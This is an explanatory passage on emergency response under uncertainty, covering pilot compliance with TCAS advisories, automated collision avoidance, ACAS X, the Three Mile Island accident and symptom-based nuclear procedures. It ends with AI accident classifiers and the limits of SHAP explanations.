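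Even by the more forgiving method, pilots responded poorly where a response matters most. About two-thirds correctly followed "level off" advisories, but only 30 per cent correctly followed "climb" advisories and 34 per cent "descend" advisories. Nearly a quarter of the pilots told to climb or descend had not measurably responded after eight seconds. More time did not help much. Among "climb" advisories still active after 12 seconds, 21 per cent of responses were correct under Method B.

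The effect on safety is harder to measure. The researchers compared the vertical distance at the closest point in encounters where the aircraft passed within a nautical mile horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically. For "descend" advisories, scored by Method A, this distance averaged 407 feet when pilots complied, 295 feet when they responded too weakly and 60 feet when they went the wrong way. The averages fall in the expected order, but they come from four, twelve and two encounters, respectively. Results for "level off" advisories were mixed, and in one group the opposite responses had the largest average distance. Many of those aircraft were going to level off 1,000 feet apart anyway, so the distance is weak evidence of the advisory's effect.

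The radar study did not investigate why pilots deviated, but an earlier survey suggests some reasons. *TCAS RA Survey*, a summary on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, reports the answers of 3,800 pilots from 90 countries about the five years to 2017. In 45 per cent of the cases in which pilots had not followed an advisory, they said they could see the other aircraft or had avoided it visually. In another 15 per cent, they said the advisory had ended before they could respond. The survey's analysts considered about 38 per cent of the deviations potentially legitimate, for reasons such as these short advisories or closeness to the ground.

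The analysts estimated from the survey that about 11 per cent of advisories were not followed, far below the radar figures. The survey measures what pilots recall, while radar measures what the aircraft did. A pilot who responds a little late or too gently probably remembers having complied, and the survey covered only pilots who volunteered. The gap suggests that weak and slow responses are a bigger part of the problem than outright refusal.

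The 2022 edition appears to be the latest public count on this scale. IATA, the airlines' trade association, planned to add Method B indicators to its flight-data dashboard in 2025. These would give participating airlines a measure based on aircraft recordings, but airlines seldom publish such results.

### Train the pilot, or let the aircraft respond?

One way to address poor compliance is better training. In the survey, pilots who had trained without being told that an advisory was coming tended to react better in real events. The survey also found that training covered the more demanding advisories, in which the aircraft must cross the other's altitude, only about 30 per cent of the time. After the radar results appeared, pilots' and controllers' associations asked airlines to make responding to advisories a focus of recurrent training. According to FlightGlobal, they also warned crews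 not to assume that an aircraft they could see was the one on the display.

Training has to prepare pilots for an event that may come once in several years and last less than half a minute. The alternative is to automate the response. *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*, from the European air traffic research partnership SESAR Joint Undertaking, argues that coupling TCAS to the autopilot would solve the problem that pilots often do not respond in the way TCAS is designed for.

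Airbus's AP/FD TCAS function already lets the autopilot follow a collision-avoidance advisory. The conventional procedure, which IATA recommends, is to disconnect the autopilot and fly the advisory by hand. With the Airbus function, pilots can leave the autopilot on and check that the vertical speed moves into the permitted range, or fly by hand with guidance on their displays. The automatic manoeuvre begins within three to five seconds. If it begins after three seconds, an acceleration of 0.15 g is enough, so starting promptly also makes the manoeuvre gentler. In September 2021, about a third of A330s and A320-family aircraft were flying with the function enabled. The radar study did not separate these aircraft from the others, so we cannot tell from it how much the function helps.

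Airbus' *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts* (2021) also describes a function that prevents some advisories. After a traffic advisory, it reduces the vertical speed of an aircraft that is about to level off. Fewer unnecessary advisories should give crews less reason to doubt the next one.

Some fighter aircraft can avoid a crash without the pilot acting. Since 2014, American F-16s have carried an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent and the pilot has not reacted, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. In 2016 it recovered the F-16 of a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona and was diving faster than sound. By the early 2020s the US Air Force credited it with saving more than ten pilots.

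The system's designers ranked their requirements: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid the collision. Preventing the crash came third because pilots who fly low on purpose would switch off a system that kept interfering. The system therefore waits until an alert pilot would already have pulled up, which typically leaves a second or two. Pilots can accept an unexplained manoeuvre more easily because they should almost never experience one while flying normally. But responding so late leaves little margin for errors in the map or in the estimate of the aircraft's position.

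The Airbus function keeps the pilot as a monitor, while the fighter system is most useful when the pilot is unable to fill that role. Garmin's Autoland applies the fighter system's approach to an entire landing. In both kinds of design, a false trigger can cause a real manoeuvre before anyone questions it, as the Boeing 737 MAX accidents showed.

### ACAS X, a table in place of rules

TCAS's successor, ACAS X, looks up its advisories in a large table of numbers that a computer calculated in advance, instead of following written rules. The FAA has funded its development since 2009, partly to reduce unnecessary advisories.

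To produce the table, engineers describe how aircraft are likely to move and assign a cost to each undesirable outcome. A collision has an enormous cost, while an alert or a reversal has a small one. A method called dynamic programming then starts at the moment of closest approach and works backwards, finding the best action for every situation. In simplified form, the expected cost of taking action $a$ in situation $s$ is

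$$J(s,a) = C(s,a) + \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\min_{a'} J(s',a')$$

Here $s$ includes the vertical distance between the aircraft, their vertical speeds and the time remaining. $C$ is the immediate cost, and $P$ is the probability that the situation becomes $s'$ a moment later. The last term assumes that the system will choose the best action from then on.

The actions include waiting, so the table also determines when to wait. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the penalty is 10,000 for a collision and 1 for an alert. Ignoring other penalties, an alert is worthwhile only if giving it now, instead of a second later, lowers the probability of a collision by more than 1 in 10,000. Because its sensors are imperfect, ACAS X estimates a range of possible positions and speeds in flight and weights the table's entries by how likely each one is.

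ACAS X falls between programmed automation and a learned system. Engineers choose the model and the costs, but nobody writes the individual responses. An investigator can retrieve the table entries behind an advisory and recompute them, which is not possible with many learned systems. The entries can show, for example, that climbing had a lower expected cost than descending, but they contain no rule that a pilot could read and judge. A strange recommendation might come from the aircraft model, the costs or the sensor estimate.

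To validate ACAS X, developers generate large numbers of artificial but realistic encounters, including close ones that rarely occur, and run the system through them in fast simulations. European analysts have put ACAS X and TCAS through the same encounters, some taken from radar recordings, to compare safety and the number of disruptive advisories. In 2015, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory proved conditions under which an advisory would keep two aircraft apart, and found cases in which the version of ACAS X at the time gave advice that did not meet those conditions. Their analysis was a useful check because it did not depend on how often such cases appeared in a simulation.

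The simulations also have a weakness, because the European comparison assumed a standard pilot who responds in five seconds with the right acceleration, and the radar study suggests that many real pilots do not. A better table cannot make up for a crew's late response, although coupling the system to the autopilot might.

Deployment has been slow. ACAS Xa, the version for large aircraft, has met ICAO's standards since November 2022, and Europe approved it for use in March 2025. A month later, EUROCONTROL still could not say when the first equipped aircraft would fly there, because some components lacked regulatory approval and manufacturers had not made clear when they would supply the system. Airbus's automatic response did not yet work with ACAS Xa. Because so many TCAS units are installed, TCAS still protects most airliners in 2026.

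### Memory items and checklists

The response to a resolution advisory is one of a few "memory items", actions that pilots perform without opening a checklist. Procedures for other emergencies also separate what a crew must do at once from what they can read step by step. The following examples are typical of airliners.

| Emergency | From memory | With a checklist, or after diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
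| Collision advisory | Fly the required vertical speed | Report it; find out how the conflict arose |
| Terrain warning | Apply full power and pull up | Establish whether the warning was genuine |
| Loss of cabin pressure | Put on oxygen masks and establish communication | Find out whether the pressure is controllable |
| Unreliable airspeed | Disconnect the automatics and set a known pitch and power | Identify which instruments are trustworthy |
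| Engine fire or severe damage | Identify the engine together, then shut it down | Plan the diversion and landing |

Most actions in the middle column are holding actions. If the airspeed readings disagree on a Boeing 737 with its flaps up, the crew set the nose four degrees above the horizon and the engines at 75 per cent fan speed. This keeps the aircraft at a reasonable speed, whichever sensor has failed, while the crew work out which one it was. Oxygen masks likewise help whether a door seal or a valve has let the air out.

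Engine shutdown is different because it is right only for the damaged engine. The crew must identify that engine before they act, so procedures require both pilots to confirm the correct control before one moves it. Boeing also tells crews to concentrate on flying after take-off until the aircraft is at least 400 feet above the runway. Memorised actions were available to the Kegworth and TransAsia crews, but they used them on the wrong engine. Practising such a sequence until it is fast does not make pilots more reliable at identifying the damaged engine.

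Memory is also unreliable for long procedures, because people under stress skip steps or do them in the wrong order. Manufacturers have therefore kept memory items few and short and moved the rest to printed or electronic checklists. A checklist protects against forgetting, but it takes time to find and read, and its writers must have foreseen roughly the right situation, as the crew of Flight 1549 discovered. Many cockpit checklists also begin with the name of a failure, so the crew have to decide which failure they have before they can choose one.

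## How do nuclear operators stabilise a reactor before they know what failed?

Nuclear operators once had to identify a failure before they could choose an emergency procedure. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island led regulators and plant owners to rewrite the procedures.

### Three Mile Island

Shortly after 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps stopped feeding water to the steam generators of a reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania. The plant was a pressurised-water reactor, which keeps the water around its fuel under high pressure so that it doesn't boil. This water, the coolant, carries heat to the steam generators, where it boils water in a separate circuit to drive the turbine. With the pumps stopped, the steam generators removed less heat, so the coolant grew hotter and its pressure rose. A relief valve opened, and eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the reactor tripped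 (shut down automatically).

The valve should have closed about five seconds later, but it stuck open and coolant escaped through it. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took this to mean it had closed. About two minutes into the accident, falling pressure automatically started the emergency pumps, which injected about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. Within a few minutes, an operator had shut down one pump and cut the total flow to less than 100 gallons a minute.

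The operators were watching the water level in the pressuriser, a tank that normally holds a cushion of steam and controls the coolant's pressure. Their instructors had taught them never to let it fill completely, because that makes the pressure hard to control and can damage the system. The coolant had begun to boil, and steam in the reactor was pushing water up into the pressuriser while the system as a whole was emptying. The operators saw the level rising, concluded that the reactor had too much water, and drained off still more water.

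Other readings contradicted the operators' view. The coolant pressure was falling, and the pipe below the relief valve reached 285°F, when one emergency procedure listed 200°F as a sign of an open valve. The operators discounted the temperature because a slight leak had kept the pipe hot for some time before the accident. More than 100 alarms had gone off, and the printer that recorded them fell more than an hour and a half behind. The valve stayed open for two hours and 22 minutes. Much of the core was above the water for long periods, and the fuel was severely damaged.

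The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the core would not have been damaged if operators had left the emergency pumps alone, even with the valve stuck open. But the Commission rejected "operator error" as the fundamental cause and pointed to poor instruments, training and procedures, and to warnings that the industry had ignored. In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had interfered with the same kind of pumps when they saw the same rising water level and falling pressure. That reactor was running at only 9 per cent power, and nobody passed the lesson on to other plants.

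The emergency pumps were programmed to respond automatically to low pressure, and they would have protected the core even if nobody had identified the leak. The operators undid this correct response because they had the wrong explanation for what they saw.

### Heat after a reactor trip

According to Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*, the fuel still gives off heat equal to roughly 7 per cent of the reactor's previous power immediately after a trip, about 2 per cent after an hour and 1 per cent after a day.

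On these figures, a large reactor that produces 3,000 megawatts of heat in normal operation would still produce 210 megawatts just after the trip and 60 megawatts an hour later. Sixty megawatts is enough to boil away about 1.6 tonnes of water a minute at atmospheric pressure. The trip therefore cuts the heat sharply, but it gives people time to investigate only if water keeps reaching the core and something carries the remaining heat away.

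### The 30-minute rule

Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), expects automatic systems to protect the reactor at first. Under ONR's guide for its inspectors, *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a reactor's safety should not depend on operator action for about 30 minutes after the control room receives an indication that a safety system is needed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and the western European regulators' association have similar rules.

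ONR describes the 30-minute figure as a design principle, based on the premise that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an unexpected event, when they face many alarms and do not yet know what is happening. The figure did not come from measuring how long operators need, but the time-reliability curve described earlier gives it some support.

The rule restricts what designers may rely on, but operators may still act sooner. They can start a safety system by hand before the automation does, or try to restore one that has failed. But they should not be able to turn off or turn down a working safety system while the signal that started it persists. At Three Mile Island, where the pressure kept falling, this restriction would probably have kept the emergency pumps running. Its drawback is that it would also keep a system running in response to a false signal.

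ONR's timing test can be written as follows. Let $T_1$ be the time when the operators receive the indication, $T_p$ the time when they are ready to act, $d$ the time they need to carry out the action, and $T_3$ the latest time at which the safety system can start and still bring the plant to a safe condition. The designer may assume that manual action begins only at

$$T_2 = \max(T_1 + 30\ \text{min},\ T_p)$$

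and must show that

$$T_2 + d < T_3$$

Suppose an alarm sounds at minute 0, the crew need 18 minutes to decide what to do, opening the necessary valves takes 8 minutes, and cooling must start by minute 45. The designer still has to assume that the crew start opening the valves at minute 30 and finish at minute 38, seven minutes before the deadline. If the crew needed 40 minutes to decide, they would finish at minute 48, which is too late. The designer would then have to automate the valves or give the plant more time, for instance with a larger water tank.

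ONR makes exceptions where there is little to diagnose. A crane driver at a nuclear site can respond to an alarm in much less than 30 minutes, because the driver is already in control of the load and the right action is always to stop. Workers at a nuclear chemical plant may need to evacuate sooner. At older facilities that do not meet the rule, the operating company must show why automating the action is not reasonably practicable and that people can perform it in time. The rule does not cover accidents more severe than the plant was designed for, but ONR tells inspectors to treat claims about early operator action in such accidents "with considerable caution".

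The United States considered a general time rule for more than 20 years and did not adopt one. According to *Item B-17*, the NRC's record of the issue, staff raised it in 1978, when plants relied on operators for some urgent actions. At some plants, operators had to switch the source of emergency cooling water before a storage tank ran dry. In a 1982 assessment, the staff assumed that trained operators would fail once in 100 attempts in the stressful early period, while automatic controls would fail once in 10,000. These assumptions favoured automation, but the staff acknowledged that a more detailed analysis could change the balance of benefit and cost by a factor of 10 to 100.

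Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory tried to replace such assumptions with measurements from training simulators. In the programme's final report, *Safety-Related Operator Actions*, Kozinsky, Gray and colleagues described the lack of comprehensive, objective data as a major obstacle. Most of the available figures came from other fields, such as aviation, or from expert opinion.

The American Nuclear Society published a time standard anyway, *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions* (1984). In 1995, NRC staff proposed closing the issue by endorsing a later edition, but the agency's advisory committee objected because the standard's technical basis was not available for review. The NRC closed the issue in 2000 without new requirements, citing better training, simulators matched to individual plants, risk studies of every operating plant, and symptom-based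 procedures. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), gives methods for calculating, validating and tracking the time limits on manual actions.

### Procedures that do not start with a diagnosis

Engineers write each event-based procedure for a particular accident, such as a broken steam pipe. The crew decide which of these accidents best explains their readings and follow the procedure for it. This can give them the most suitable recovery if their diagnosis is right, but if it is wrong, or if two unrelated things have failed, they may follow instructions that do not fit what has happened.

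The IAEA's *Developments in the Preparation of Operating Procedures for Emergency Conditions* (1985) describes alternative emergency procedures that several countries developed. They assume that a crew can usually decide what to do without knowing how the plant got into its present state. Some are organised around individual measurements, some around safety functions and some around the condition of the whole plant. Engineers often call all of them symptom-based.

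After a rapid shutdown at a typical pressurised-water reactor, the crew begin with the same procedure whatever the cause. They check that the control rods are in the core, the turbine has stopped, the safety equipment has electricity, and any emergency cooling the plant needs has started. If something has not worked, they start it by hand or use a backup. They begin diagnosing what failed only after these steps.

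Meanwhile, somebody checks the critical safety functions. Each function has a status tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about measurements such as temperature and pressure. The answers lead to a colour, from green for satisfactory to red for an immediate threat. The widely used procedures for Westinghouse reactors put the functions in this order:

| Critical safety function | Typical measurement | Example of a restoring action |
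|---|---|---|
| Keeping the chain reaction stopped | Neutron level | Insert control rods or inject boron, which absorbs neutrons |
| Core cooling | Temperature of the coolant leaving the core | Restore emergency injection |
| Removing heat through the steam generators | Their water level and supply | Restore the water supply |
| Protecting the reactor vessel | Coolant temperature and pressure | Stop cooling the vessel too quickly |
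| Protecting the containment building | Pressure inside the building | Start the water sprays |
| Amount of coolant | Pressuriser level | Adjust the flow of water |

When a check shows red, the crew interrupt their current procedure to restore the affected function. If two functions are red, they restore the one higher in the table first. According to the IAEA, the restoring action need not be the best response to the accident, as long as it protects the function until the crew know enough to choose a better one. They then diagnose the event again and may move to a different procedure. The checks continue throughout, so the crew have repeated chances to notice an earlier mistake. They can leave a complete account of the cause to the post-trip review.

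Pressuriser level, which misled the operators at Three Mile Island, comes last in this order. Core cooling is near the top and is measured separately, so a reassuring pressuriser level is not enough to show that the core is safe.

The rules for stopping emergency injection have changed in a similar way. In an example that the IAEA reproduces, the crew may stop it only if the coolant pressure is above a set limit and rising, the pressuriser level is high enough, the coolant is well below its boiling point, and the steam generators can remove heat. At Three Mile Island, the level was high but the pressure was falling, and the coolant soon began to boil. A crew following this rule would have left the pumps on without needing to know that the valve was open. But engineers wrote rules like this with hindsight, so the fact that this one would have worked there is little evidence of how well such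 rules would work in a different unexpected failure.

### A small leak or a broken tube?

A small leak from a coolant pipe and a ruptured steam-generator tube look similar at first. Each steam generator contains thousands of thin tubes, with radioactive coolant inside them and the turbine's water outside. Coolant from a broken tube flows into the turbine's circuit, which is at lower pressure, while coolant from a leaking pipe usually collects inside the containment building.

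| Stage | Small leak inside the containment | Ruptured steam-generator tube |
|---|---|---|
| First signs | Coolant pressure and pressuriser level fall | The same |
| Automatic response | Reactor trip, then emergency injection if pressure falls far enough | The same |
| Crew's first steps | Verify the trip and injection; check the safety functions | The same |
| Signs that distinguish the two | Pressure, radiation or water level rises in the containment building | Radiation appears in a steam line, or the water level in one steam generator rises unexpectedly |
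| Next steps | Keep the core covered while cooling the reactor and lowering its pressure | Isolate the damaged generator, cool the reactor with the others and lower the coolant pressure |
| Emergency injection | Continue until the conditions for stopping are met | Stop once conditions allow, to avoid feeding the leak |

Injecting water protects the core in both accidents, so the crew can start before they know which one has occurred. After a tube rupture, however, continued injection pushes more radioactive coolant through the break. The damaged steam generator may fill with water, and its relief valves can then release radioactive material directly into the air. The leaked water also never reaches the bottom of the containment building, where pumps could return it to the core. The crew have to identify which generator has the broken tube in time to isolate it, and then lower the coolant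 pressure until little or nothing flows through the break.

Designers of symptom-based procedures have recognised this limit. One set that the IAEA describes has a procedure for the first actions after a reactor trip, three for general problems with cooling the reactor, and one for a ruptured steam-generator tube, the only accident with its own procedure.

The distinguishing signs can also be missing when the crew look for them. On 14 March 1993, a steam-generator tube ruptured at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona. The crew twice reached the step that checked for this accident while the radiation monitors were not in alarm. Their training had encouraged them to follow the procedures strictly and not to repeat the diagnostic steps, but they still realised what had happened. They chose a procedure for restoring a safety function, which let them deal with the loss of coolant and gave them another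 chance to diagnose the rupture. They brought the plant to a safe state.

### When the procedures fit badly

Human factors researchers have used cases like Palo Verde to argue that crews need to understand the event even when they have symptom-based procedures. To test this, Roth, Mumaw and Lewis (1994), in *An Empirical Investigation of Operator Performance in Cognitively Demanding Simulated Emergencies*, filmed crews in the training simulators of two American plants. Up to 11 crews from each plant dealt with two difficult emergencies, giving 38 cases to analyse. The researchers looked for things the crews did without a specific instruction, such as searching for the cause of an unexpected reading.

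In one scenario, high-pressure coolant leaked into the residual heat removal system, a low-pressure system for cooling the reactor after shutdown. A pipe in this system then burst outside the containment. The procedure required crews to identify and isolate the leak but gave no details of how.

An alarm from the residual heat removal system sounded shortly before the reactor tripped. Five of the 11 crews noticed it, and all five checked the system's readings and found them abnormal. Of the six crews that missed it, five did not detect the abnormal readings. Four of these six identified the problem only after an instructor, playing a worker elsewhere in the plant, called with information about it. Early detection mattered because the crews could isolate the leak only before the pipe burst.

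By the end, eight crews had a specific and plausible explanation that covered all the main signs. Two thought there were two separate leaks, and one had only a vague idea of the problem. Ten crews considered closing a valve that might stop the leak, and all ten got the idea from their understanding of the situation, not from a step in the procedure. Six decided to close it. Four delayed, two of them because they had no procedural guidance.

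In another scenario, the crews lost the water supply to the steam generators, restored it, and then returned to a procedure with steps that would have cut it off again. Most crews recognised this and skipped those steps. But their judgment could also mislead them. Two crews attributed falling readings to the cooling of the reactor and decided against starting emergency injection, although there was also a leak. This was a milder version of the mistake at Three Mile Island, where a plausible explanation led operators to withhold water the reactor needed.

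Roth and colleagues concluded that symptom-based procedures had greatly reduced, but not eliminated, the need for crews to work out their own diagnoses and responses. The researchers chose difficult scenarios, so the results do not show how often real emergencies require such judgment. Four of the 11 crews in the first leak scenario also included somebody who already knew about the event, but two of those four were among the three crews that did not reach a full explanation.

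### Does judgment help or hurt?

Massaiu (2016), in *Operators' Autonomous Decisions During Emergencies*, reviewed three later sets of experiments at the Halden reactor research project's simulator in Norway. In one set, 14 Swedish crews faced a difficult version of the tube rupture, based partly on Palo Verde, in which the radiation signs that would normally direct them to the right procedure were missing. Nine crews still entered that procedure, using their own knowledge of the plant.

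Another experiment tested five American crews from three plants. American crews have a reputation for following procedures more strictly, but the researchers found large differences between them. In a scenario in which the reactor lost its normal means of removing heat, the two strictest crews had the most trouble late in the event:

| Result | Three more flexible crews | Two stricter crews |
|---|---|---|
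| Time spent cooling with high-pressure injection | 57, 73 and 96 minutes | 118 and 137 minutes |
| Crews that cooled the reactor too much, threatening the vessel | None | Both |

Across the scenarios, strict crews were not consistently faster. One crew sent workers to measure radiation in a steam generator's sampling lines but did not open the valves that would let water into those lines. The crew was waiting for an explicit condition in the procedure, then forgot about the measurement and missed a chance to revise its diagnosis.

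Five crews are too few to separate the effect of strictness from that of skill. Massaiu notes that less proficient crews tend to follow procedures mechanically when a situation overwhelms them, so some of the strictness may have resulted from poor performance. The researchers designed the scenarios so that following the procedures literally would cause problems. In more ordinary accidents, strict crews might do as well as flexible ones or better.

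In the remaining experiment, researchers counted every initiative taken by six Swedish crews, meaning any intentional action that the current procedural step had not directed. About 60 per cent had positive consequences for the plant. Crews that took more initiatives did not perform better overall, but those with a higher proportion of successful initiatives tended to. The researchers attributed poor decisions to insufficient engineering knowledge and unfamiliarity with how the plant behaves in unusual accidents.

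A 60 per cent success rate does not support letting crews override safety systems whenever they think they understand the event. Crews can be forbidden to interfere with emergency cooling but still be free to look for a leak, repeat a diagnostic step or ask a colleague to take a measurement. These actions usually carry much less risk and can correct the crew's understanding of the plant's condition.

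Strict compliance can also be defended even when it gives a worse result. Roth and colleagues describe, without endorsing, the view that the procedures exist to prevent core damage and need not provide the best response to every complication. On this view, some delay is acceptable if it stops crews from improvising and causing a worse accident. The Halden results illustrate the drawbacks of this policy, since the strict American crews had avoidable releases of radioactive material and smaller safety margins. They do not show that flexibility would reduce the risk of core damage across all accidents.

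### Better procedures, training and a second opinion

When a procedure doesn't fit an event, its writers can revise it. At the time of the first leak scenario, the plant's procedure for a loss of coolant had no direct link to the procedure for a leak into a connected system. A later version of the industry guidelines that plants base their procedures on added that link. Such revisions help with known problems, but a longer set of procedures is harder to navigate, and no writer can foresee every combination of failures.

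Training can prepare crews for the gaps that remain. *Cognitive Skill Training for Nuclear Power Plant Operational Decision Making* (Mumaw, Swatzler and colleagues, 1994) addressed the reasoning skills that operators need in addition to knowledge of the procedures. More than 20 years later, Massaiu found that simulator sessions still concentrated on carrying out procedures correctly in about the first hour of an emergency. Guidance for that hour is usually detailed. Crews need more judgment later, when the plant's condition depends increasingly on what they and the equipment have already done.

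After Three Mile Island, the US industry also added a shift technical advisor to control-room crews. The advisor has engineering expertise and is supposed to take an independent view of the accident. In one arrangement the IAEA describes, the operators follow an event-based procedure while the advisor monitors the overall state of the plant. If that procedure is not working, the advisor can order them to switch to one based on the plant's state.

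Roth and colleagues found some support for this idea. In the first leak scenario, three crews replaced an implausible explanation with a better one, and each time the better explanation came from someone other than the person who had proposed the original. That person need not be the technical advisor, however. Ten crews considered isolating the leak, and in only one was the advisor among those who suggested it.

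Massaiu concluded that the advisor role had fallen short of its aims because advisors often spend emergencies helping the crew follow the procedures. An advisor who works through the same steps and readings may repeat the crew's mistake. AI diagnosis tools could provide another check on the crew's diagnosis, but they would need to catch errors that both the crew and the advisor miss.

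## What can AI systems do in an emergency, and what can they say about their reasons?

Most US nuclear plants are adopting AI systems in 2026 that search documents. Machine-learning systems that diagnose accidents, adjust reactor controls or rank airports for a diverted flight exist mainly as research.

### What is in use in late 2026?

In August 2026 the Californian company Atomic Canyon launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) for US plants. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes two parts. One uses regulatory guides and technical reports to answer plain-language questions, and the other finds records of similar past problems. Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors, took part in six months of trials. Atomic Canyon was still developing a troubleshooting assistant and hoped to start a pilot later in the year.

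According to an IEEE Spectrum report quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), most of the 94 US reactors have adopted AI in some form, but NIVA and the language models of another supplier, Nuclearn, "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". That statement covers only two products. More broadly, the consultancy Adelard's review for ONR, *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026), judged that the industry was at an early stage of deploying and regulating AI. None of these accounts describes a learned system that acts or advises in a live reactor emergency.

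Zaremba (2026) reports in *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?* that the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented a more ambitious plan in July 2026 for a five-layer AI system that would control reactors from design to decommissioning.

In aviation, the German Aerospace Center is developing a cockpit adviser called the Intelligent Pilot Advisory System. It was still unfinished in December 2025, when *Interpretable AI-Enhanced Multi-Criteria Decision-Making for Time-Critical Emergency Applications* (Djartov, 2025) proposed a method it could use to rank diversion airports. Other cockpits may already have learned systems, and this one example can't rule that out. But TCAS, whose instructions pilots now follow within seconds, is programmed rather than learned, and its successor, ACAS X, uses a table that engineers can recompute.

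### A classifier that names the accident

An accident classifier takes readings such as pressure, temperature, water level and radiation and returns a type of accident from a fixed list, usually with a percentage. Given 50 readings every second for a minute, or 3,000 numbers, it might return "ruptured steam-generator tube, 94 per cent".

Because real accidents are rare, developers typically get the training data from a plant simulator. They pick an accident and run it many times with different break sizes, starting power levels and equipment failures. They know the right answer for each run because they chose the fault. They train the model on some of the runs and test it on the others.

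Developers need to keep whole runs out of training to get a meaningful test, because two moments from the same simulated accident look nearly alike, and a classifier trained on one will probably recognise the other. Even then, a perfect score only shows that the classifier agrees with the simulator. If the simulator represents boiling in the core badly, the classifier will learn the same mistake and the test won't reveal it.

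Najar and Wang (2026), in *Explainable AI Models for Enhancing Operator Reliability During Reactor Design-Based Accidents*, trained several kinds of model to classify accidents from the concentrations of radioactive substances. They found that a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, was accurate and needed less computing time. Different accidents release radioactive substances by different routes, so the concentrations help identify the accident. But this evidence may arrive late, since a crew would like to know what has failed before much radioactivity has escaped from the fuel.

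A classifier that scores well in tests can still raise many false alarms in service. As an invented example, suppose one recognises 95 per cent of tube ruptures and mistakes 5 per cent of harmless reactor trips for ruptures. Out of 1,000 harmless trips and 20 ruptures, it would report 50 false ruptures and 19 real ones, so only 28 per cent of its rupture reports would be right. The confidence percentage on the screen could be far higher, because developers often train on similar numbers of runs for each accident and the model has no other information about how common each one is. A rupture report is more likely to be right if the crew can already see coolant pressure falling, because that rules out most of the harmless trips.

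### Events that are not on the list

Many classifiers give each accident on their list a score $z_i$ and turn the scores into percentages with the formula

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If three possible accidents score 5, 2 and 1, the first gets about 94 per cent. The percentages always add up to 100, even if the real event is none of the three. A high percentage therefore means that one accident fits much better than the others, though it may still fit badly.

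A separate check can compare the readings with those in the training runs. Take two readings, coolant pressure and pressuriser level, and let $z_1$ and $z_2$ now be the number of standard deviations by which each differs from its average in training. If the two readings have a correlation of $\rho$, a standard measure of how unusual the pair is, the squared Mahalanobis distance, is

$$D^2 = \frac{z_1^2 - 2\rho z_1 z_2 + z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

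Suppose the two readings nearly always rose and fell together in training, with $\rho = 0.95$. $D^2$ is 2.3 if both are 1.5 standard deviations above average, but 90 if the level is 1.5 above and the pressure 1.5 below. For normally distributed data, an alarm set at $D^2 = 9.2$ would go off in 1 per cent of familiar events. It would catch the second pair, though neither reading is extreme by itself. This combination of high level and low pressure confused the operators at Three Mile Island.

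Real plant data are less tidy. Developers would set the threshold using runs kept out of training. A lower threshold flags more strange events but also more ordinary ones. Some failures will pass the check because their readings look normal. Adelard describes the AI failures that are hardest to detect as "plausible but wrong" and expects them to go unnoticed until they begin to affect other plant systems. It also warns that engineers may find it very difficult to estimate how often a system will encounter an event outside its training.

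When the crew sees a warning that an event is unfamiliar, they know to give little weight to the event name on the screen. The warning doesn't identify the event, but they can carry on with their symptom-based procedures, which don't require a name.

### Which readings produced the answer?

A common way to explain a classifier's answer is feature attribution, which divides the credit for the answer among the inputs. The best-known method, SHAP, uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a game's winnings among cooperating players. In this case, the players are sensor readings.

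Suppose a classifier uses only two readings, and its estimate of the chance of a tube rupture depends on which of them it has:

| Readings supplied | Estimated chance of a tube rupture |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10% |
| Low coolant pressure only | 20% |
| High steam-line radiation only | 50% |
| Both | 90% |

If pressure comes first, it raises the estimate by 10 percentage points, and radiation then adds 70. If radiation comes first, it adds 40, and pressure then adds another 40. SHAP averages over the two orders:

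$$\phi_{\text{pressure}} = \frac{10 + 40}{2} = 25, \qquad \phi_{\text{radiation}} = \frac{70 + 40}{2} = 55$$

The two contributions add up to 80 points, which is exactly the rise from 10 to 90 per cent. With $n$ readings, the method averages over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the full set of readings, $S$ is any group of them without reading $i$, and $v(S)$ is the classifier's estimate when it has only the readings in $S$. Fifty readings can form about a thousand trillion groups, so software uses either approximations or shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model.

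The display might read "steam-line radiation +55, coolant pressure +25". This describes only the classifier's calculation, though it could be mistaken for an account of the accident. Radiation in the steam line is a result of the broken tube, not its cause. The list doesn't give the order of events or show what would stop the leak. If the radiation monitor were stuck at a high value, the classifier would still give its reading 55 points. The operators at Three Mile Island could have named the reading behind their conclusion, the pressuriser level, but that conclusion was wrong.

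The numbers also depend on choices that a crew would not see. Software usually can't remove a reading from a trained model, so it substitutes values from a set of comparison events. If every comparison event has low pressure, the starting estimate in this example is 20 per cent, and the software attributes all 70 points of the rise to radiation and none to pressure, even though the classifier and the plant are the same as before.

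Duplicate sensors can even change which kind of reading ranks first. Suppose the plant has two radiation monitors that always agree, and the classifier needs only one. The same formula now gives 30 points to pressure and 25 to each monitor, so a crew member glancing at the top line would think pressure mattered most. Grouping related sensors before calculating the contributions avoids this, but someone has to choose the groups.

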